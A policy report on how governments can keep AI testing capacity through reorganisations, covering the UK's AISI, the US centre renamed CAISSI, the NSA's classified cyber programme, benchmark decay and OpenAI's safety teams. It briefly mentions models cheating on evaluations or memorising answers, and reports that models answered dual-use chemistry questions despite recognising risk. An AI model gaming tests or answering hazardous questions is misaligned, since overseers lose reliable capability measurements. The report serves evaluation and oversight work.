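AISI does not fit any of the four kinds. It is a research organisation inside a ministry, with close links to the intelligence agencies and no power to compel anyone. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. AISI's website still named the old department at the end of November.

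AISI reports funding of £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised it a further £120 million, but the Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the period the money covers, so AISI's new annual budget is unclear. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that AISI's founders had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. This has probably helped it to recruit.

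AISI's legal position has changed much less than its budget. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records the minister's reply that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In October 2026 the government said it would consider stronger protections linked to a cyber security bill, and its examples concerned essential services and incident reporting. A month later the prime minister was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

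Even so, AISI has achieved a good deal through voluntary cooperation. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by the American centre. Neither body could force a developer to cooperate, so the difference is probably due more to money, staff and working relationships than to law.

The move to the Cabinet Office brings AISI closer to both decision-makers and politics. On 30 November 2026, AISI published a warning to the prime minister, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's finding that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". AI companies probably did not welcome the letter. But the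 prime minister had asked AISI to publish it, so it does not show that AISI could publish something he wanted to keep quiet.

A government that has time to legislate could combine the strengths of these bodies by keeping the testers together in a civilian body with its own budget, giving a regulator the power to obtain models for them, and attaching a small classified team. One official should be responsible for the whole arrangement, or each body may assume that another is doing the work. If a government has only weeks, it should put the existing team in whichever body can pay the staff and protect their material. Parliament can give that body legal powers later, but replacing a team that has dispersed may take years.

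### Two handovers that fell short

In 2016, the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) set up the Polio Transition Independent Monitoring Board to monitor the transfer of polio work to national governments. The board's *The lost art of future-proofing* (2025) reports that in 2017 national ownership was patchy and leaders had put off key decisions on governance and funding. Planners had expected to finish eradication first and then hand over the work. When outbreaks worsened in 2019, eradication and the handover needed the same staff and equipment, and handover planning had to wait in some places.

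Progress was still poor in early 2025, when WHO assessed 21 priority countries. Seven reported that they had completed their plans, but several acknowledged that their governments had little ownership of the process, and some plans dated from 2021. Most countries still relied heavily on WHO for surveillance. The board found that the timetable depended too much on when donors had money and too little on whether countries were ready.

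National budget rules often made it hard to move polio money into routine vaccination, and many polio staff thought that joining the general health service would damage their careers. Ministers gained credit from public vaccination days but almost none from surveillance, which few voters see. An AI testing team could face all of these problems when it joins a larger agency, including the lack of political credit, because a clean test result gives a minister little to announce. The two cases differ in resources. Many of the countries taking over polio work have fragile health systems, while AISI and the AI Office belong to rich governments that could afford to continue the work if they chose.

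The United States had a comparable experience in Russia, where from the 1990s its Department of Energy paid for fences, alarms and accounting systems at sites that held plutonium and highly enriched uranium. In 2002 Congress told the department to work towards a system that Russia alone would support by January 2013. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2007 that security had improved but that it was uncertain whether the improvements would be maintained in the long term. American officials struggled to get into some sites to check the equipment, and the auditors doubted that Russian sites would have enough money to maintain it.

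American-funded work was still going on when the deadline passed. The broad 1992 agreement behind much of the cooperation expired in June 2013, and a narrower arrangement replaced it. In late 2014, after relations broke down over Ukraine, Russian officials told the Americans that they would end most of the joint work. The improvements at the sites remained, but the United States lost much of its ability to check whether anyone was maintaining them.

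Most AI handovers would take place within one country, where the government can order its own agencies to cooperate. The Russian case is more relevant when the monitoring body depends on access from another country. For example, AISI relies on American companies for early access to their models, and a political dispute could end that access even if Britain had arranged the handover well.

In both cases the outgoing funder had more influence over the timetable than the organisations that were supposed to take over. It would be safer to end the old programme only after the new one has been shown to work.

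### The handover step by step

The first step in the handover is to establish a legal basis. A statute can name the function, the body responsible for it and that body's duty to report, even if it creates no new power over developers. If there is no time to pass a statute, the minister and the receiving body can sign a renewed agreement that covers the same points.

Britain moved AISI much faster than this. Markson (2026) reports in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* that the government wanted its changes to take effect on the day of the announcement where possible. Lionel Tarassenko warned in the House of Lords that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of leading AI models (Computer Weekly, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). AISI was evaluating the latest models by October, so any interruption to its testing was much shorter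 than a year. However, AISI had the advantage of moving as a whole, and a body that takes over the tests without the staff who run them needs the longer procedure.

The new body next needs contracts with developers and security clearances for its staff. An agreement with the old team may not carry over, so each new contract should name the new body and settle who may see the model, how the testers will protect it and what they may publish. The old contracts should stay in force until the developers have signed the new ones, so that if a developer refuses, the minister finds out while the old team can still test that company's models. Clearances and approval of secure rooms can take months, so work on them should start at the same time as work on the contracts.

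Both teams then run the same tests and compare results. They should use the same versions of at least three models: one known to have the dangerous capability, one known to lack it, and a new release that neither team has tested. The new team first copies the old team's set-up exactly, which shows whether its equipment works. It then repeats the tests with its own prompts and tools, which shows whether its staff can get the best performance out of a model without help.

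A handful of runs will not settle whether the teams agree. If each team makes n runs and their success rates are p₁ and p₂, the approximate 95% margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Suppose the old team succeeds in 9 of 12 runs and the new team in 6 of 12. The difference is 25 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 37 points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the teams instead succeed in 75 and 50 of 100 runs each, the margin falls to about 13 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. More runs need not be expensive. At the median cost of $168 per run that AISI recorded for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 100 runs would cost about $17,000.

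If the new team's scores are clearly lower, it is probably eliciting less of the model's capability. The teams should treat the higher score as closer to the model's true capability unless the model cheated or had seen the answers. They should keep working in parallel until at least one major new model has come out, because copying an old test is easier than adapting it to a new model. At Tarassenko's figure of three generations a year, a new one would arrive about every four months, so six months of parallel work should normally be enough.

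The receiving body then decides whether to accept. A named senior official should sign for each function, and only after the staff are in post, the contracts are in force, the money is in the body's own budget and the test results agree. Australia has a useful model for part of this. Its guide to moving work between departments now covers the statements in which a minister sets out expectations for a regulator and the regulator responds, according to the Department of Finance's *Table of Changes to the Machinery of Government Changes Guide* (2026). The official must also be free to refuse. If nobody will accept a function, the minister must find another body to take it or record its loss as a risk the government is taking.

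An outside reviewer should check the evidence before the official signs. The reviewer needs some power, as the polio monitors' experience shows. They made eight recommendations in 2024 and judged a year later that the response fell short of the changes required. For AI, the finance ministry could agree to keep paying the old team until the reviewer confirms the conditions are met.

The old budget should end only then. The cost of paying two teams at once is limited, though it will look wasteful to a finance ministry. If the old testing team costs £20 million a year, keeping it for six more months costs £10 million. If the new team fails during that time, the government still has a working team.

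A programme that loses its funding suddenly will not have six months for a handover. Its managers should first give the sensitive material to a named custodian and ask developers to extend their contracts, even for a few weeks. They should then try to move the core testers as a group, and have them run at least one important test alongside the new team before anyone leaves.

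## The United States from the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The United States has kept its AI testing centre open inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but the centre has changed substantially. In three years it has had three names, at least three directors have left, and the administration has restricted what it publishes. None of these changes needed a new law.

### From Biden's order to the first renaming

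The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. NIST held its first public workshop for the institute in November 2023, according to Oduro's *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025). FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* reports that by February 2024 the institute had a director, Elizabeth Kelly, and a consortium of more than 200 universities, unions, non-profits and other organisations. In April it hired Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI, to design and conduct tests of the most advanced models. Money was already tight, and Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024) reports that NIST was asking Congress for $65 million to carry out key parts of Biden's order.

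Under Kelly the institute also signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. President Trump revoked Biden's order after taking office in January 2025, and Kelly left in February. CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* (2025) notes that the new administration's plans for the institute were unclear at the time.

The institute nearly lost its staff because of a personnel policy that had nothing to do with AI. On Trump's first day, the Office of Personnel Management suggested in a memo that federal agencies consider firing probationary employees, who include new hires and some recently transferred or promoted civil servants. The institute was so new that virtually all of its staff were on probation, according to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. The personnel office later added a paragraph saying it was not directing agencies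 to fire these people, and the institute kept its staff. Any new testing body is vulnerable in this way, because general cuts that start with the newest employees can remove its staff without anyone deciding to end its work.

In May 2025 the administration was considering renaming the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reports that an early draft of the announcement left its responsibilities largely unchanged. The final name, announced on 3 June, was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, but he kept dual-use testing among the centre's duties. The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers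 and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also look for back doors in foreign systems and oppose foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome.

Oduro objects that the new mission made the centre the main government contact for industry and dropped the old commitment to work with academics and civil society. She also says the narrowing began before Trump's return, when a proposed working group on society and technology became one on safety and security. Her criticism mostly concerns AI harms other than dual-use capabilities, such as discrimination. For cyber, biological and chemical testing, the 2025 change affected the centre's name and priorities much more than its tasks.

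### Directors, access and publication in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director. Transformer reports that people attributed the move partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him.

The centre's access to models nevertheless grew. On 5 May NIST announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and said that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, developers supply versions with reduced safeguards, and the new agreements allow testing in classified environments. The new agreements brought the number of developers that had arrangements with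 the centre to five. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section on the three new agreements from its website without giving a reason.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that assigned three other agencies to set up classified tests of AI cyber capability. Reports soon followed that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on the most advanced models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised these reports in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the National Security Agency's (NSA) part in testing but asked the administration to let the centre publish its research where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

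The halt was partial. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. The centre's assessment of GLM-5.3 followed in September. Both models are Chinese and open-weight, so the reports contain little that an American developer would want to keep secret. The restriction may therefore apply mainly to American models, but the public accounts do not give its exact terms. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing some of its safety reports, according to ABC News.

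The GLM-5.2 report is an example of what the public loses when such assessments stay private. CAISI judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, so it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. AISI also found a four-month lag for this model on short cyber tasks. The two bodies share research, so their results may not be fully independent, but outsiders can at least compare them. CAISI places models on a common scale, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model that solves half the tasks would solve about 91% with 400 more points.

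The autumn renaming changed little by itself. Trump had started calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September, and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In late November, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeated the duties from the 2025 announcement almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

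The changes in leadership were more serious. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST also became the centre's acting director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, as carried by ABC News, does not identify the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Informal reporting could mean anything from occasional briefings to approval of test results before anyone else sees them.

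The office might be connected to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, but no one has publicly confirmed this. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the force with three other officials, and that it answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff. Its stated task is to coordinate federal work on AI and the government's dealings with companies, infrastructure operators and the public. The announcement gave the force no testing role, but it could influence testing by deciding which results reach the president and which agencies act on them.

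### The money and H.R. 9363

The centre received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The same annual appropriation had to support agreements with two developers in 2024 and five by May 2026. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split over two years, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. Counting the loan probably explains why Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times the American centre's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times.

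A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 9363, would raise the centre's authorised funding to $20 million a year. At a hearing in July, its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, agreed that it needed more resources, because testers can earn much more in the private sector.

The bill authorises only $20 million partly because of a House rule. Transformer explains that a bill cannot authorise more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the centre. FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

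The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, but in July it still had to pass the full House and the Senate. Even if it became law, it would only set the amount that Congress may appropriate, and Congress would have to provide the money separately. In November, after fiscal 2027 had begun, ABC News still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text before the committee, would give the centre a basis in law for five years and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The Commerce Secretary could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal federal pay rules. The centre could conduct classified evaluations, and its director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.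 These provisions address the centre's lack of influence. An annual report to Congress on its budget, goals and staffing gaps would make a gradual decline easier to notice.

The bill would do less for the centre's independence. It allows the director to publish evaluations but does not require publication, and information a company supplies could become public only with the company's consent. No government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities, and the centre would have no regulatory or enforcement powers. The bill also does not protect the director from dismissal. It would therefore not have prevented Burns's removal or the June restriction on publishing. It mainly protects the centre from closure, because a future administration would find it harder to abolish a centre that Congress had ordered it to run.

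### The NSA and the classified programme

The June executive order asks the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capability of advanced models. They also decide how capable a model must be for the programme to cover it. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, is only consulted on developing the tests.

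The programme is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, but Trump rejected it because he thought it would hold back innovation. The Brennan Center points out that the order does not specify what happens if the agencies have not finished after 30 days or disagree with the developer about a danger. The developer could apparently release the model anyway, though it would risk a conflict with the government.

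The NSA has since become more prominent in the programme. In late August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to all the models on the market (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, he did not name the companies in the talks, confirm that any had provided an unreleased model, or say whether the arrangement for testing models before release was fully running. The NSA has had its own AI Security Center since 2023, but ExecutiveGov does not mention it, so the Center's role in the programme is unclear.

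Kosiba was also talking about getting better AI for the NSA's own work. An agency can learn a lot about a model's dangers by using it, but if it wants early access for its own operations, it has a reason not to offend the developer.

Moving tests to a powerful agency does not guarantee access either, because a political dispute can interrupt testing at an intelligence agency as well as at a civilian one. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026 during a dispute between the company and the government. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

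The Brennan Center reports problems at the other agencies in the programme: CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead work on AI risks in general. The report is critical of the administration throughout, but the loss of staff is a practical obstacle whatever one thinks of the policy.

The classified programme also covers less than the centre does. The order concerns cyber capability, while the centre's duties include biological and chemical risks. In August the White House told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models. If officials allowed the centre to shrink because they thought the NSA had taken over its work, no other body would be as clearly responsible for biological and chemical risks or open-weight models under the published arrangements.

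### What continued and what moved

The table applies the list of essential functions to the American centre. Its entries are based on public evidence, and knowledge of classified work could change several of them.

| Function | Position in November 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Continued at the centre at least into July; three other agencies are developing classified cyber tests | The centre had agreements with five developers; it is unclear whether the classified programme has tested a model |
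| Watching open-weight and foreign models | Continued in public | The centre released assessments of GLM-5.2 in July and GLM-5.3 in September |
| Receiving incident reports | Unclear | The centre's list of duties does not include it; the June order creates a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Renewing tests | Continued in part | The centre worked on a chemistry benchmark in October; outsiders cannot see any new classified tests |
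| Warning decision-makers | Apparently moving closer to the White House | Two former officials described the informal reporting |
| Publishing | Restricted since June, probably most of all for American models | Budd and members of Congress questioned the halt; reports on Chinese models still appeared |
| Guarding sensitive material | Unclear | Developers had supplied models with reduced safeguards; their present protection is not public |

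Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing leading models and doing research. The October chemistry benchmark and guidance on AI incidents show that joint work continued after the renaming. This evidence does not show how many American models the centre now tests, or how thoroughly.

The June order may have split the testing of developers' models between two offices. The centre still has agreements to test models before release, while the NSA and its partners want early access for cyber tests. Having two groups of testers could be useful if they use different methods, but it could also waste scarce staff on repeated tests. The order gives Commerce a say in designing the tests, but the two groups would also need to exchange results to coordinate well.

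Where sensitive material is held deserves more attention than it has received. Testers need models with weakened safeguards, and a growing number of agencies may hold such models. Transferring the material from the centre to the NSA could improve security, or it could leave copies in both places. Outsiders do not need to know where the material is, but a congressional committee should be able to find out who is responsible for it.

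### Independence or influence

Critics think the centre is losing its independence and worry that the White House could alter its findings, or withhold them to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and pushes privacy and civil rights aside. He argued that the government should explain such important decisions in public. The removal of Burns and the restriction on publishing support the critics' concern, but there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result.

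Supporters of the new arrangement expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Developers may also share more if they know the results will stay private. The May agreements give this view some support, because they brought in three more developers and allowed testing in classified environments. But they also show that the centre could do classified work without a move to the NSA.

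There is less evidence that closeness has given the centre influence. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fall had reportedly received a briefing on the technology, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The centre had technical knowledge but little effect on the decision. The reported link to the White House is more recent and may bring more influence, but the centre's budget had not visibly grown by November.

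Outside evaluators can replace only some of what the public has lost. Under the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, companies will work with independent auditors, but critics quoted by ABC News question what role that leaves for government testers. A company can limit an outside evaluator's access or end the contract. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests at least one large developer sees a use for government testing alongside its own.

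A testing body can keep its methods secret without keeping every result secret. In Britain, AISI tested OpenAI's Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off and still published how the model performed. AISI has now published recent results on leading American models that the American centre has not provided. The centre could do something similar by publishing its main conclusion and sending the technical details only to people with clearance. This would protect most of the secrets that concern the NSA and give Congress a way to check whether testing continues. Publishing an assessment that embarrassed a major American developer would be better evidence of the centre's independence than another change in its name or reporting line.

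## Keeping staff, tests and computing power

A government that ends its testing programme can keep a residual unit, a small team that runs the most important tests and can rebuild the rest if the danger grows. Whoever sets the unit's budget needs to know which resources the government could replace within weeks and which would take years.

### What a residual unit needs

The unit depends most on engineers who can draw out a model's full ability. They write the prompts, connect the model to tools, work out why it stopped halfway through a task and restart it. If they do this poorly, a dangerous model can look safe. The skill comes from practice with the newest models, so an engineer who spends a year on something else has a lot to relearn.

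Engineers cannot always tell whether a laboratory protocol or an attack would work, so the unit also needs specialists in cyber, biology and chemistry, some with security clearances. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, made this kind of judgement when it tested unreleased models with written questions, including some about troubleshooting agents that could serve as weapons. It concluded that the models might help experts with sophisticated planning despite blind spots on dual-use topics, a conclusion that a score alone would not have supported.

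A small unit can borrow some of its specialists. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that evaluators from across the US government can take part in CAISI's tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security. But their home agencies may want them back in an emergency, just when the unit needs them.

Contacts at developers matter as much as the written agreements. Someone at the company has to supply the right version of the model, raise its usage limits and explain odd results. The agreements can also change with the politics. NIST renegotiated its earlier ones to fit instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the White House's AI plan, as Edwards notes. Contacts in two countries give some protection. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements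 with the American and British testers, so the company would still work with one if the other closed.

The times in the table are judgements, except those for the two named tests.

| Resource | Time to replace | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rented computing | Days to weeks | Supply of the newest chips |
| Secure computing for unreleased models | Six months to two years | Building work and official approval |
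| Engineers who draw out a model's ability | Three to nine months to hire, then months of practice | Private-sector pay |
| Cleared weapons and cyber specialists | One to two years | Few candidates, slow clearances |
| A new cyber test | Five months for AISI's Zero Energy | Skilled builders |
| A new secret chemistry test | Up to 20 months for DualChem, from agreement to release | Expert writers and reviewers |
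| Developers' trust | Unpredictable | Depends on past conduct and politics |

### How tests expire

Tests become less useful over time, even if they don't change. The most common cause is saturation, when strong models all score so well that the test no longer separates them. One example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a 2024 set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that three of four open-weight models scored between 83% and 86% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. The top two were a tenth of a percentage point apart, with a margin of error of almost two points each. All four models date from 2025, so these questions are even less useful for comparing the leading models of late 2026. The 408 chemistry questions still separate the same four models, with scores from 65% to 77%.

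The problem extends well beyond WMDP. Ellison, Lee and colleagues found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (August 2026) that many tasks in such tests are no longer informative. A harder group of tasks still separates the models, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter most for real-world risk.

They used item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each model. In the simplest version of the theory, a question that a model answers correctly with probability P gives this much information about the model's ability:

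P(1 − P)

The chance of a right answer multiplied by the chance of a wrong one is 0.25 when the model has an even chance of being right, and 0.0475 when it has a 95% chance. The easy question therefore gives testers about a fifth as much information. A small unit can drop its easiest questions, lose little information, and spend the money on hard ones.

Hard questions also have to test knowledge relevant to the risk. Epoch AI considers the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about biological risk than WMDP, partly because it covers the practical knowledge that people usually pick up in a laboratory.

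Leaked answers spoil a test differently, by inflating the score. If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and gets a share a of the rest right, its score will be c + (1 − c)a. A model with a true success rate of 50% that has memorised a fifth of the answers will score 60%, and the testers will overestimate the danger. Memorisation can have a much larger effect, as it did when Irregular tested GLM-5.3.

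MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST announced a general programme in July 2026 in which outside experts can submit datasets and NIST tests models on them without letting developers train on the data. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, not weapons, but a residual unit might be able to use the same arrangements for some of its less sensitive questions.

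Errors in the answer key usually push scores down. If the key is wrong for 10% of the questions, a perfect model will score about 90%, and testers may think it can still improve. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test. Errors can also make a test too easy, as the misconfigured router did in Zero Energy.

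Testers can renew some cyber tests by collecting new software flaws. *CyberDualEval* (November 2026) divides each of 430 tasks built from vulnerabilities into three phases (analysing the flaw, demonstrating it and writing a working exploit), which makes 1,290 tasks. For some of them, the researchers built environments to check whether the model's answer works. A residual unit could repeat the method with flaws that became public after a model's training ended. This would reduce the risk of memorised answers, but it would not prevent saturation if models found the new flaws just as easy.

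### What Inspect preserves

AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source in May 2024. The user supplies a set of tasks, a way for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the model, with tools and an isolated computing environment if necessary, and records each step. Anyone may copy and change the code, so other testers could keep using and maintaining it if AISI closed. If AISI also handed over these records, a successor could see exactly how AISI had run each test.

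Inspect gives its users no authority over developers. A company that lends AISI an unreleased model with weakened safeguards has no reason to lend it to everyone who downloads the software. The public package also excludes AISI's secret test sets, since publishing them would make them useless as tests. Users also need engineers to get a model to show its full ability and to update the code when developers change how their models connect to it.

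Secret tests are also harder to run when the model is secret, because the testers don't want the developer to see their questions and the developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for secure computing between organisations. If the research succeeds, a unit with little secure computing of its own could test models on developers' machines without revealing its questions. For now, it needs its own machines or a developer it trusts.

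### DualChem and dependence on a contractor

The American centre has tried to get a new secret test by sharing the work with a company. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a chemistry test released on 28 October by Scale AI, which builds tests and supplies data for AI developers. Experts chose the 600 questions, which cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The test is held-out, meaning that Scale keeps the questions secret.

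Scale ran DualChem on about 30 leading models. A typical model answered about 50% of the dual-use questions correctly and the best answered about 67%, so the test still has room to measure improvement. With 600 questions, the margin of error on a single model's score is about four points, which is small enough to separate strong models from average ones.

The models' lack of caution worried the researchers more than their accuracy. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts' ratings. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dual-use, it usually answered. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Scale produced these figures itself. It describes the test as a way to study how much models help novices, but the reported results come from models working alone.

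The agreement behind DualChem dates from February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. According to Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), Scale builds and runs the tests, while the government supplies subject knowledge and interprets the results. When it announced the partnership, Scale AI argued that this arrangement would spare governments the cost and delay of building their own testing facilities. That argument is reasonable for a small unit, which could not keep a full team of question writers busy all year.

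But a government that pays others to design and run a test may lose the ability to check either the test or how it is run. Under the 2025 arrangement, developers that test voluntarily with Scale can decide whether to share their results with the government. Scale also has commercial ties to the companies whose models it tests. Meta, which develops its own advanced models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025. There is no evidence that this affected DualChem, but a government should not have to rely on a supplier's good conduct.

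A residual unit can limit the risk through its contract, which should give it its own copy of the questions, answers and scoring code, with the right to change them and pass them to another contractor. At least two of the unit's own staff should be able to run the test without help. The unit should also rerun a sample of the contractor's tests on each major model, because a contractor's mistake could otherwise go unnoticed until the contract ends.

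### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

A team can rely on a promise of computing power only if somebody can enforce it. OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. The team did not test for dual-use capabilities, but a testing team inside a larger organisation could lose its staff and resources as the Superalignment team did.

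OpenAI publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received anything close to this. One said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth year. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew fourfold, a fifth of the original amount would be only 5% of the new total.

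In practice, OpenAI reassessed the team's computing budget every quarter, and senior managers routinely rejected its requests for more. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, confirmed part of this account when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when the other leader, Ilya Sutskever, joined the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. One said it had existed from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

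After both leaders left, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the team would become part of OpenAI's broader research. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by promising to improve safety work and put more emphasis on testing models under development. These promises could have benefited dual-use testing, but they did not settle who would continue the team's longer-term research.

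Reassigning staff did not keep all of them at OpenAI. Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who had left by August 2024, including cofounder John Schulman and Collin Burns, who later briefly directed the American testing centre.

OpenAI closed two more teams in the following two years. Miles Brundage, who led work on AGI Readiness (how prepared OpenAI and the world were for much more capable AI), announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that the company would split up his team. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), his former colleague Rosie Campbell later testified in court that team members could look for other jobs at OpenAI but that she had not seen suitable ones. The same article dates the end of Superalignment to late 2024, but news reports from May 2024 are more reliable on this point because they were written as it happened.

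In early 2026 OpenAI also closed its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's aim that advanced AI should benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that all seven employees moved to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) quotes him describing the new role in terms of the same mission. Neither article names a team that took over the mission alignment team's other duties.

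In all three cases OpenAI offered staff other work, which is better than dismissing them but does not ensure that anyone takes over their old tasks. A residual unit should have a written list of who is responsible for each function after a reorganisation. Its computing budget should be a fixed sum or number of chip-hours per quarter, in an account that only the unit can spend from. Setting the budget as a percentage invites the kind of dispute that OpenAI had.

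### Chemical weapons inspectors after the stockpiles

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has had to keep its expertise after finishing its largest task. For about 25 years its inspectors watched governments destroy their declared chemical weapons, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of them. The OPCW still had to inspect chemical plants, investigate alleged attacks and oversee the destruction of weapons that Japan had abandoned in China.

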